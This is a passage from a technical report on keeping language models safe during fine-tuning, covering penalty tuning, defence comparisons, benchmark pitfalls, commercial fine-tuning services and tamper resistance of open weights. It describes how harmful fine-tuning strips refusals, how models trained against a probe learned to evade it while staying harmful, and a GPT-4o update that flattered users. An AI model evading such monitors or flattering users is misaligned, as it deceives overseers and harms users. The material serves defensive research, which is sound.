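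A single score for a whole batch can also hide a harmful example. Suppose $\lambda$ rises linearly from 0.1 at a risk of 0 to 10 at a risk of 1. If a batch contains one harmful example with a risk of 1 and ten harmless ones with a risk of 0, the average risk is about 0.09 and $\lambda$ is about 1.0, whereas the harmful example alone would have received a $\lambda$ of 10. Scoring examples separately would help, but *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* points out that safety can change even within one response.

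A classifier that reads activations can also fail because training changes those activations. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models trained to satisfy a fixed classifier of this kind learned to shift their activations across its decision boundary, while most of their output remained harmful. The risk is smaller if the critic only sets $\lambda$ and the program does not train the model to lower the critic's score. Even then, a classifier fitted to the original model may become less accurate as the weights change, so a developer should recheck it during the run.

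Both critics look for harm in the data, so even a perfectly accurate one would give benign data a low score, although such data can also remove refusals. The pull would then be weakest in exactly the runs where an honest developer expects no trouble. Setting a minimum value of $\lambda$ for every batch is a simple precaution, though it slows learning slightly.

### Choosing the strength by experiment

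Whichever method a developer uses, some number remains to be chosen, whether $\lambda$, a limit or the range over which a critic can vary the strength. The most reliable way to choose it is to try several values:

1. Fine-tune with strengths spaced by a constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and include a run without the constraint. Keep the data and all other settings the same.
2. Measure utility and the attack success rate for each run, and plot one against the other. Add the aligned model before fine-tuning, which shows how much safety there was to lose and how much of the task the model could already do.
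3. Discard the runs whose attack success rate is above an acceptable limit, and pick the one with the highest utility from the rest. If there is time, try a few more values near it.
4. Test the chosen model once on harmful prompts that played no part in training or in the choice.

The plot often has a bend, beyond which strengthening the constraint adds little safety. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which trains a small safety add-on for a finished model, the curve bent at a middle setting. *BSO* (2026), which varied a penalty during alignment training, also found the best balance at a middle setting. If no run is both safe and useful, a finer search is unlikely to help much, and the developer needs a different method or better data.

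Azarbal and colleagues used such plots to compare whole methods, since a method tested at one strength may look bad only because that strength was wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects. Giving those examples more weight improved general alignment but reduced performance on the medical task. Longer training with a KL penalty eased this trade-off.

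The last test needs fresh data because, in the same experiments, models given few alignment examples tended to learn those particular examples without becoming better aligned elsewhere. A developer who tests only the prompts used in the penalty would see excellent safety results at almost any strength.

Choosing the best of many runs tends to make the chosen model look safer than it is. Suppose ten strengths all have a true attack success rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 100 prompts. By chance, the best of the ten will typically score about 2%. A fresh test of the chosen model removes this bias, as long as the developer does not use the result to choose again. Repeating the final run with different random seeds is also worthwhile, because Azarbal and colleagues found wide variation between six seeds in one of their two settings.

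A provider cannot practically run a sweep for every customer. It could instead run one on a range of typical datasets, including some with harmful examples, and pick a strength that is safe on all of them. Customers whose data would be safe to train on with a weaker constraint would then lose some utility.

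## Choosing a method and testing the result

Tuning the strength of one method doesn't show a developer whether another would have done better. Most papers compare a new method with a few older ones, on models and data that the researchers chose themselves. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* offers the broadest side-by-side test of the approaches covered so far. Its value as a guide is limited because it tests for emergent misalignment but not for lost refusals, and because the researchers developed the method they recommend.

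### Six methods on the same bad data

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Every run used the same LoRA settings and 5,400 examples from one of these datasets. Each trained model answered eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

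The models also answered new questions from the field they were trained on, such as legal questions after training on bad legal advice. Bad answers to these questions show that the model learned its training data. The researchers wanted a method to leave this narrow learning intact, because a method that blocks it might also block useful learning.

| Method | Misaligned answers, legal data, 7B | Misaligned answers, average, 7B | Misaligned answers, average, 32B | Incoherent answers, average, 7B | Bad answers in the training field, average, 7B |
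|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.29% | 18.8% | 30.3% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.21% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature matching (LDIFS) | 26.75% | 18.8% | not reported | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vectors | 1.00% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.46% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% random helpful examples | 2.33% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
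| 5% selected helpful examples | 0.79% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

(The averages are over the four datasets. The selected examples are those with the largest perplexity gap, without refusals.)

The paper concludes that selected examples work best overall, but that conclusion depends on how much weight a developer gives to the last column. Persona vectors had the lowest average misalignment at both sizes, and on the 32B model they beat selected examples on all four datasets. They also produced far fewer incoherent answers. Selected examples rank higher mainly because the model trained with them still learned to give bad answers in the training field. A provider might be glad to lose that ability, as long as the model still learns whatever is useful in the customer's data.

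The larger model needed more added data. Average misalignment was 4.5% when selected examples made up 5% of the data, 0.8% when they made up 20%, and 0.3% when they made up 50%. Narrow learning stayed about the same. Training time rises with the number of added examples, so the extra time is no longer negligible. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, improved from a weak defence on the 7B model to a fairly good one on the 32B model.

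Small differences in the table mean little, because every score comes from a single run. The paper reports both 2.21% and 2.96% for the KL penalty at the same strength on the legal data, a larger gap than the one between persona vectors and selected examples on that data. The test also used only eight distinct questions, so one or two could strongly affect a score.

The researchers chose each method's strength using the same four datasets and questions, and then used that strength for all four datasets. This put the KL penalty at a disadvantage on insecure code. At a third of the chosen strength, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.54% of the time and still wrote insecure code about as often as after ordinary fine-tuning. On the legal data, the same weaker penalty left misalignment at 18.4%.

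### What the methods cost on harmless tasks

Three harmless tasks tested whether the methods interfere with ordinary learning. The first was arithmetic with redefined operators, in which a plus sign might mean subtraction, so the model had to give answers that would normally be wrong. The second was answering questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers and which the model had hardly seen. The third was school mathematics, on which Qwen2.5-3B was trained by reinforcement learning.

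| Method | Redefined operators, hardest version | Faroese questions | Mathematics by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary training | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Feature matching (LDIFS) | 37.7% | 39.5% | not tested |
| Persona vectors | 39.2% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 38.4% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
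| 5% random helpful examples | 38.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected helpful examples | 38.5% | 40.3% | not tested |

The KL penalty completely prevented the model from learning the redefined operators but slightly improved its Faroese. Both tasks required the model to move far from its original answers, so a task's novelty alone doesn't predict whether the penalty will prevent learning. The difference may be that the original model assigned high probability to wrong answers about the operators but was uncertain in Faroese. The KL penalty is larger when a model moves away from a confident answer.

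Even so, the complete failure is surprising for a penalty with a weight of only 0.1. Suppose the original model is practically certain of one answer and the task requires another, which the model now gives with probability $p$. If the divergence puts the reference model first, the loss is roughly

$$-\log p - 0.1\,\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 1/1.1$, or about 0.91, so the model should have learned most of the task. One possible explanation is that the program averaged the ordinary loss over the tokens but summed the divergence, which would make the penalty many times stronger. A developer should check whether a program averages or sums each term before copying a published $\lambda$.

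Persona vectors did well on both supervised tasks. Over five runs on the Faroese questions, they raised the average score from 40.7% to 48.9%, and the researchers are not sure why. They did badly in reinforcement learning, where the model learned nothing at the weaker of two settings and its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 38.3% at the stronger one. These accuracies are averages over three runs on 100 test problems, and the runs at the stronger setting varied widely. With the malicious vector switched on, the model solved between 0% and 11% of the problems during training, so few of its answers earned a reward. The experiment used only harmless mathematics, so it measures how much the methods harm performance in reinforcement learning, but not whether they prevent misalignment there.

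These methods need only modest extra computing. Finding a persona vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and the developer can reuse the vector. The researchers call the KL penalty's overhead negligible. They assume elsewhere that a training step takes nine times as much computing as a single pass through the network, so the penalty's extra pass would add about 11%.

### Why published results do not form a ranking

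A developer choosing a defence against lost refusals has to rely on many separate papers. In their survey, Huang and colleagues listed the kinds of fine-tuning data used to test each defence but declined to say which defence was best. Some papers used only benign data, others used only harmful data, and even papers that studied the same kind of data used different datasets.

Lisa, which alternates between safety data and user data, shows how much the conditions matter. Four studies tested it with 10% harmful data:

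| Study | Model and task | Harmful replies, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful replies, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, who proposed Lisa | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 51.6% | 40.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 48.0% | 5.6% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, average of four tasks | 70.7% | 52.5% |
| *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, sentiment | 89.0% | 78.5% |

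Lisa removed nearly 90% of the harmful replies in one study and about 12% in another. In the last row, accuracy on the sentiment task was 53.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 55.4% with Lisa, where guessing would give about 50%. The model did not learn the task in either run, so the test cannot show how well Lisa balances safety against utility.

The starting model is another source of variation. Huang and colleagues point out that using a publicly released chat model is simpler, but outsiders don't know how its developer aligned it. A defence might work only because of some step in that unknown process. Researchers who align a model themselves avoid this problem, but their models are often less safe to begin with, as in the original tests of Lisa.

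A method can preserve refusals after benign fine-tuning but fail when some of the data is harmful, so testing it only on benign data can be misleading. The same 2026 comparison tested SaLoRA, a version of LoRA that keeps updates away from features the model uses on harmful requests. After benign fine-tuning, both models with SaLoRA refused 99% of harmful requests, but ordinary LoRA did almost as well, at 95% and 99%. When 5% of the data was harmful, SaLoRA lowered the attack success rate only from 96% to 84% on the Llama model and from 94% to 88% on the Qwen model.

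### Lessons from a common benchmark

A shared benchmark can remove some of these differences. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal states that can weaken its safety. For nearly every pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and reported the most harmful result. They counted only results where the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this rule, some models that had lost most of their general ability appeared very harmful.

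The defences in the benchmark are applied before a model is released, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods a provider would use during fine-tuning. However, they show that a test can easily be misleading.

A weak test, such as one that uses a single mild dataset, can make a defence look much better than it is. Hossain and colleagues first tuned Booster, a defence that trains the model to resist harmful fine-tuning, against a short run with 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a harder test, with more training and more harmful data, every defended model scored at least 0.82, including this one.

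Researchers who tune their own method carefully but run competing methods with default settings will tend to exaggerate their method's advantage. Hossain and colleagues tested two defences on three models, first with the published settings and then with settings tuned for each model. Tuning reduced the loss of general ability in five of the six cases. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut the drop in MMLU-Pro score from 14 points to 8.

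Some published benefits may not replicate. RSN-Tune is meant to protect a model from benign fine-tuning by strengthening its refusals before release, training only the neurons that seem to matter for safety and not for general ability. Hossain and colleagues wrote their own version and found no evidence that it gave this protection. They also found no benefit when they ran the original code, so a programming mistake in their version probably does not explain the result. The method may still work with other models or data, but the result fits Li, Su and colleagues' finding that the neurons identified as safety neurons depend on the set of prompts used.

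### When judges disagree

The way a study scores replies can by itself change the study's conclusion. A count of refusal phrases, for example, treats any reply without such a phrase as harmful, even if the reply makes no sense. Hossain and colleagues read several models' replies to harmful prompts, ten from each model. A small base version of Llama 3 continued nine of the prompts without answering them, and its tenth reply was incoherent. A phrase count would probably have given an attack success rate near 100%, although the model answered none of the requests.

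Phrase counting can also miss real harm, so *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* recommends reporting the refusal rate together with scores from a model that judges whether the content is harmful. A large gap between the two is a reason to read the replies.

Judging models also differ in the scores they give. Hossain and colleagues tested CRL, a defence that changes how a model represents harmful requests, by scoring replies with GPT-4o-mini, which followed a written rubric, and with a small Gemma model trained to imitate such scores. After malicious tampering, GPT-4o-mini gave replies an average harmfulness score of 0.85 both with and without CRL, while the Gemma model gave them 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without it. A researcher would therefore report no benefit from CRL using only GPT-4o-mini, but a modest one using only the Gemma model.

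A model can get a lower harmfulness score without refusing more often. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8B version scored 0.84, but they refused at nearly the same rate. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. Hossain and colleagues had to look at refusal, detail and persuasiveness separately to see this.

Coherence scores help prevent a similar error in tests for emergent misalignment. In the Qwen2.5 comparison, an incoherent answer could not count as misaligned, so a method could lower its misalignment rate by making the model less coherent. Persona vectors did roughly this at the weakest setting on insecure code. The share of misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the share of incoherent answers rose from 19% to 55%.

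Measures of utility need checking as well. TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated tampering, appeared to reduce Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18%. However, the scoring program had marked 22% of the model's replies wrong because they contained no answer letter. When a language model graded the replies instead, the score rose to 24%. The defence had damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning, but somewhat less than it first appeared.

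### A test protocol

A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing a few methods on its own model and data. A reasonable test has six parts:

1. **Baselines.** Test the aligned model before fine-tuning, then after ordinary fine-tuning with a low learning rate and a warm-up. If safety examples are available, include a run that simply mixes them in. A careless baseline can make an unnecessary method look valuable, as the runs without warm-up did in Qi and colleagues' experiments on harmless data.
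2. **Equal tuning.** Give each method the same number of trial runs to find its strength. Use separate prompts for the final test.
3. **Several harmful ratios.** Use clean data and mixtures with, for example, 5%, 10% and 25% harmful examples. The harmful examples in the training data, those the method itself uses and those in the test must all be different, and should preferably come from different collections.
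4. **Several learning rates.** Include at least one above and one below the usual value, because some defences fail when training becomes more aggressive.
5. **Several random seeds.** Repeat every condition at least three times and report the spread as well as the average.
6. **Several measures.** Record the attack success rate with a judging model and a phrase count, utility on the new task, general ability, coherence, and refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If the data might cause emergent misalignment, add open-ended questions, including some in the format of the training data.

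No single measure can replace the others. Hossain and colleagues compared changes in harmfulness and in general ability over 48 combinations of model and tampering, and found only a weak correlation (−0.39). Different tests of harmfulness can also give different results. The correlations between their main test and three others ranged from 0.54 to 0.71.

The number of test prompts limits how small a difference the developer can detect. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ harmful prompts, the margin of error is roughly

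$$\pm\, 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an attack success rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 50 prompts and 2 points with 700. If a model refuses all of 50 prompts, its true attack success rate could still be as high as 6%. *Antibody* uses 699 harmful prompts and averages over three seeds, which is enough to separate methods that differ by several points. More prompts do not reduce the variation between training runs, so a developer needs both enough prompts and several runs.

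Testing every combination of four harmful ratios, three learning rates and three seeds would take 36 runs per method. Changing one setting at a time from a standard condition would take 18, or 72 runs for two methods and two baselines. The Qwen2.5 researchers estimate 0.8 hours per run for a 7B model, so 72 runs would take about 58 hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to generate and score the replies. A provider can do this once for each model it offers, but an individual developer may have to test fewer conditions. For that developer, using several seeds and a dataset close to the real one probably matters more than testing a wide range of learning rates.

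### Matching methods to situations

The best method to try first depends on how far the developer trusts the fine-tuning data, what safety data it has and whether it controls the deployment prompt. The table gives a starting point for each situation. Most of the evidence comes from the researchers who proposed each method, usually on models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Combining two methods may help, but their effects don't simply add up, as Qi and colleagues found when they combined recovery training with their constraint. The developer should therefore test the combination itself.

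| Situation | Method to try first | Main cost | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trusts its data | Low learning rate with a warm-up | A few trial runs | Warm-up cut Llama-2's attack success rate on summaries from 23.4% to 3.8% (Qi and colleagues). Kim and colleagues found that better settings helped three small models |
| The developer trusts its data and writes the deployment prompt | Add the safety prompt only in deployment | About 3.5 points of mathematics accuracy on Llama-2 | 1.1% of harmful requests answered, against 18.1% with the prompt in training too (Lyu and colleagues) |
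| The aligned model already refuses the right requests | Replay its stored logits | Storage, and one to three points of task score | Llama-3-8B answered 4.9% of harmful requests instead of 38.3%, with no added over-refusal (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado) |
| A customer can only choose the data | Mix in refusals, along with helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous | Longer training and a risk of over-refusal | 500 to 1,000 refusals among 20,000 examples made base models much safer (Bianchi and colleagues) |
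| A provider has safety examples but cannot trust the uploaded data | Remove gradient conflicts (SafeGrad) | A second gradient at every step | At 25% harmful data, 4.2% against 37.5% for plain mixing, on one small model (Yi and colleagues) |
| A provider cannot trust the data and has only a few harmful requests | Anchor the final internal state (SBR) | About 7% more training time; effect on over-refusal unknown | 5.7% against 70.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over four tasks (Lu and colleagues) |
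| Supervised training might cause emergent misalignment | Selected helpful examples, or persona vectors if some loss of learning is acceptable | 5% to 20% more data, or weaker learning from the customer's data | Average misalignment of 1.0% and 0.8% against 18.8% on the 7B model, in single runs (*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*) |
| Reinforcement learning might cause emergent misalignment | Random helpful examples or inoculation prompting, but not persona vectors | Extra batches for the helpful examples; a possible hidden trigger with inoculation | Both kept mathematics accuracy at about 91% over three seeds. Anthropic reported that inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90% (Dubiński and colleagues) |

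## Why these methods fail when an attacker controls the training

The methods described so far protect a model only if the person running the training chooses to apply them. They therefore cannot stop an attacker who has the weights and can train the model without them. The argument has four steps:

1. Each method acts while the model trains. The training program adds a penalty to the loss, mixes in refusals or removes part of an update.
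2. Whoever controls the program can leave the method out.
3. The run produces a set of weights. A penalty affects their values, but nothing in the weights makes the next training program apply the penalty again.
4. The protection therefore ends with the run, and anyone who can train the finished model further can use the standard loss alone.

The one-weight example from the discussion of constraint strength illustrates this. The weight starts at 0, and a penalty with $\lambda = 10$ holds it at 0.09. If someone then trains the model without the penalty, the weight moves to 1, as it would have without any earlier penalty. The earlier penalty does not slow this down. At a learning rate of 0.1, one unpenalised step takes the original model from 0 to 0.10, so a model that starts at 0.09 is already almost a step ahead.

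More thorough safety training does not make refusals much harder to remove. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on refusals of 10,000 harmful questions, then put it through six tests of harmful fine-tuning. Its average score from a harmfulness classifier rose from 0.05 to between 0.74 and 0.76. The model without the extra training ended between 0.47 and 0.74, and scored lower in every test.

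Further training can also reverse emergent misalignment and bring it back. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on a few good examples, but this was largely an effect of response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The study did not test penalties, but it gives little reason to expect a model to stay aligned through later training just because it was aligned at the end of an earlier run.

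### What the provider must control

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). An attacker with full access has the weights, through an open release or theft, and can change the loss, the model's architecture and the way it runs. An attacker who uses a fine-tuning service only pays for training that the provider carries out. In that case, the provider can apply the methods in this report, as long as it controls the parts of the process that each one needs:

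| Method | Training settings | Training data and prompts | Loss | Permitted updates | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate and warm-up | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Mixing in safety examples | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Replaying stored logits | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Secret prompt | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Safety prompt only in deployment | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
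| Inoculation prompting | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Penalties on weights, features or outputs | No | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Freezing weights or restricting updates | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No |

("Sometimes" means that only some versions need this control. SBR, for example, needs a few harmful requests, while a penalty on weight distance needs no extra data.)

A provider that runs the training and hosts the model can control every column. If it lets customers download the finished weights, it loses control of any later training and of the deployment prompt, including the secret prompt and the safety prompt.

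A customer who supplies only data cannot remove a penalty, but the data still affects what the model learns, so the penalty can limit the damage without ruling it out. The result also depends on the training settings, which many services let customers adjust. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues tested Security Vectors, a defence that requires the defender to control the training run. It attaches a component already trained on harmful data and keeps it frozen, so that the model's own weights have less to learn from harmful examples. The harmfulness score was 0.05 before fine-tuning, 0.07 after the mildest test and 0.66 after the most aggressive. A provider that relies on this kind of defence should therefore also limit which training settings customers can choose.

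### What fine-tuning services do

The large commercial services publish more about checking data and finished models than about constraining the training. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads at least ten examples and OpenAI trains the model. OpenAI then tests the model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The guide mentions no penalty or other constraint during training, although OpenAI could use one without documenting it.

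OpenAI is closing this service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their existing models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

Microsoft checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older page about GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes a scan of the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. The job fails if the scan finds content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if it gives harmful replies too often. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

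A test of the finished model can detect lost refusals whatever caused them, including harmless data that passed the scan, but it does not repair the model. In its sample message, Microsoft tells the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job, which is little help if the data is harmless. The customer could add refusals to the data or train more gently, but apparently cannot add a KL penalty. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a newer guide, lists only three adjustable training settings: the batch size, a multiplier for the learning rate and the number of epochs.

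The newer guide also gives advice that conflicts with some of the research. It tells customers to use the same system message in deployment as in training, because the model may not perform as expected with a different one. This is sensible for task performance, but a customer who uses the same safety prompt in both training and deployment may weaken its effect, as Lyu and colleagues found. They tested older models, so the problem may be smaller on current ones, but customers can easily check for it before deployment.

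Amazon comes closest to offering the methods in this report. Customers fine-tuning its Nova models can mix their own examples with Amazon's, including a "responsible AI" category about safety, according to AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* guide. In the guide's example for the first generation of text models, half the data comes from the customer and 1% of Amazon's half is responsible-AI data, or 0.5% of the whole mixture. That is well below the 2% to 5% that Bianchi and colleagues needed, although their models had no refusals to begin with. Amazon's other data, such as general conversation, may also help preserve the model's behaviour.

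The mixing is optional, and customers choose the proportions. AWS recommends training without mixing for customers who care only about performance on their own tasks. This probably gives the best task scores but leaves out the safety examples. A customer who wants to preserve refusals should therefore treat safety as one of the abilities to keep, and test whether a larger share of responsible-AI data helps.

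AWS also says it uses "a robust adaptation method" to minimise changes to the base model's safety, but does not explain what the method is or how well it works. It recommends low learning rates of $1\times10^{-5}$ for LoRA and half that for training all the weights, and its example configurations include a warm-up of 10 or 15 steps. Both choices are consistent with the research on benign data. AWS also moderates the model's replies by default when the customer runs it, and the customer is responsible for testing the complete application.

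Other services let users choose the loss function. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the user writes the training loop and the loss function, the company runs the computation on its own machines, and the user can then download the trained weights. Fireworks AI also accepts a custom loss function, which requires an extra pass through the model. An honest developer can use such a service to apply almost any penalty in this report, but the provider does not impose one. Even if Tinker made a penalty compulsory, an attacker could train the same model elsewhere, because Tinker trains open-weight models.

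### Defences that have to be in the weights

When the attacker has full access, any defence must be built into the weights before release. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions for such a defence.

**Resistance** means that training the model on harmful data does not make it unacceptably harmful, or takes a long time to do so. Let $f(\theta_t)$ be the model's measured harmfulness after $t$ steps of harmful training, and $\phi$ the highest level that the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires

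$$f(\theta_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

Weak resistance allows the model to cross the limit eventually. The first step at which it does so is

$$T = \min\{\,t : f(\theta_t) > \phi\,\}$$

and the defender tries to make $T$ larger than the attacker can afford. The framework assumes that the attacker has a limited budget, too small to train a comparable model from scratch. How much protection a larger $T$ gives depends on how cheap the attack was to begin with. In the 2023 experiments, removing most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cost less than $0.20, so a defence that made this a hundred times more expensive would still leave the cost below $20.

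**Stability** means that the defended model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original. This rules out defences that work by damaging the model's general abilities.

**Generalisation** means that the defence also works against harmful data that the defender did not have. In the easier case, the attacker's examples are new but of the same kind as the defender's. In the harder case, they come from another domain, so a defence built using toxic comments might have to resist training on answers to dangerous questions.

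**Trainability** means users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the same number of steps. Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional, because a model that cannot learn anything new would still be protected. They include it because fine-tuning is useful, and because people with harmless aims would otherwise have a strong reason to find a way to remove the defence.

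It is hard to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning without affecting harmless fine-tuning. Both lower a loss by adjusting the same weights, and the model has no access to the user's purpose. A provider that controls the run has an easier problem, because it can measure the model's refusals during training and intervene at every step.

The methods in this report can meet the stability and trainability conditions if the developer chooses their strength well, but they are not designed to meet the resistance condition. SafeGrad, for example, did well on harmful data, but it was active throughout that training, so the result does not show what would happen if someone trained the finished model without it. When a method is claimed to be robust to harmful fine-tuning, it is therefore worth checking whether the defence was active during the attack or applied only beforehand.

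Researchers have tried to build resistance into the weights. RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising*, trains the model before release to make its internal states on harmful text resemble random noise, while preserving its performance on harmless text. In the six tests described earlier, it kept the harmfulness score between 0.08 and 0.13. TAR, introduced by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives it. They report that TAR resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but that RepNoise was not robust in their tests. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that removing harmful information guarantees resistance. Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out that studies use such different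 attacks and measures that their claims are hard to compare.

### Why risk assessments assume that safeguards can be removed

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a technical defence can only make this more burdensome. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

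Open release also removes a provider's other protections. Filters on requests and replies are separate programs, which anyone running the model can switch off. A company can also withdraw a model that it hosts. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because it cannot recall the copies.

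An assessment that only counts the released model's refusals therefore measures the wrong model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating harm this way. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained versions of it to see how dangerous a capable attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

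The further training brought refusals of unsafe prompts down to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. Part of that gain came from additional biology training rather than from removing refusals. But an assessor who tested only the released model would have recorded no ability on these questions.

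Once assessors assume that an attacker can remove the refusals, they need to know what the model could do without them. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with existing models. Overall, it was less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its high-risk threshold in both fields. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

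The comparison was somewhat uneven because the other open-weight models did not receive the same extra training. Wallace and colleagues therefore probably underestimated those models' worst-case abilities and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. If releases are always judged against existing models, each one may also pass because it adds only a little risk, even as the total risk keeps growing. A fixed limit on dangerous capability would avoid this.

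*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, recommends such limits. Many of the controls in their earlier framework depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. Open release removes these controls, so the same capability carries a higher risk of misuse. They therefore recommend that further safety measures be required at lower capability levels for open-weight models. They add that retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But an attacker who succeeds can pass the modified model on to people who have neither.

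Developers can also reduce the risk by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the model's original training data. According to Casper and colleagues, this seems to work best when developers remove data from whole scientific or engineering fields. Filtering has not produced durable refusals, which depend more on how a model tends to behave than on what it knows. Results also vary with the filtering method, and Wallace and colleagues found that the biology filtering used for gpt-oss had little effect.

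### Accidental loss of safety

These methods are still useful because most people who fine-tune a model are not attackers. Tse and colleagues list the unintended loss of safeguards as an accident risk, separate from deliberate tampering, and a defence against accidents only has to work for people who are willing to use it. A company adapting an open-weight model for customer service has no reason to leave out a penalty that keeps the model safe, unless the penalty makes training expensive or makes the model worse at the task.

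Wide adoption of these methods reduces accidental damage, which grows with the number of unprotected runs, but does almost nothing about deliberate misuse. Suppose 1,000 developers fine-tune a model on harmless data, and without protection 300 of the resulting models would become unsafe. If 900 of the developers use a method that prevents 80% of such failures, about 84 models become unsafe (54 from the protected runs and 30 from the others). But one attacker who leaves the method out can still produce an unsafe model and distribute it widely, so a high rate of adoption is not a reason to release a model whose underlying capabilities are dangerous.

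For the same reason, convenience matters more for these methods than it would for a defence against attackers. Many developers will keep the default settings of their service or software package, so a safe default may protect more models than a stronger method that takes weeks to set up. Providers could make a low learning rate, a warm-up and a modest share of safety examples the default, and let customers change them after a warning.

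The developer of an open-weight model could also help by publishing, along with the weights, the training settings that preserved safety in its own tests, a small set of harmful requests to use as anchors, and a safety prompt with the advice to leave it out of training. It could release the alignment data, as OLMo 2's developer did, or the stored logits for a few hundred refusals. An attacker would ignore all of this, but someone fine-tuning the model in good faith would not have to reconstruct how it learned to refuse.
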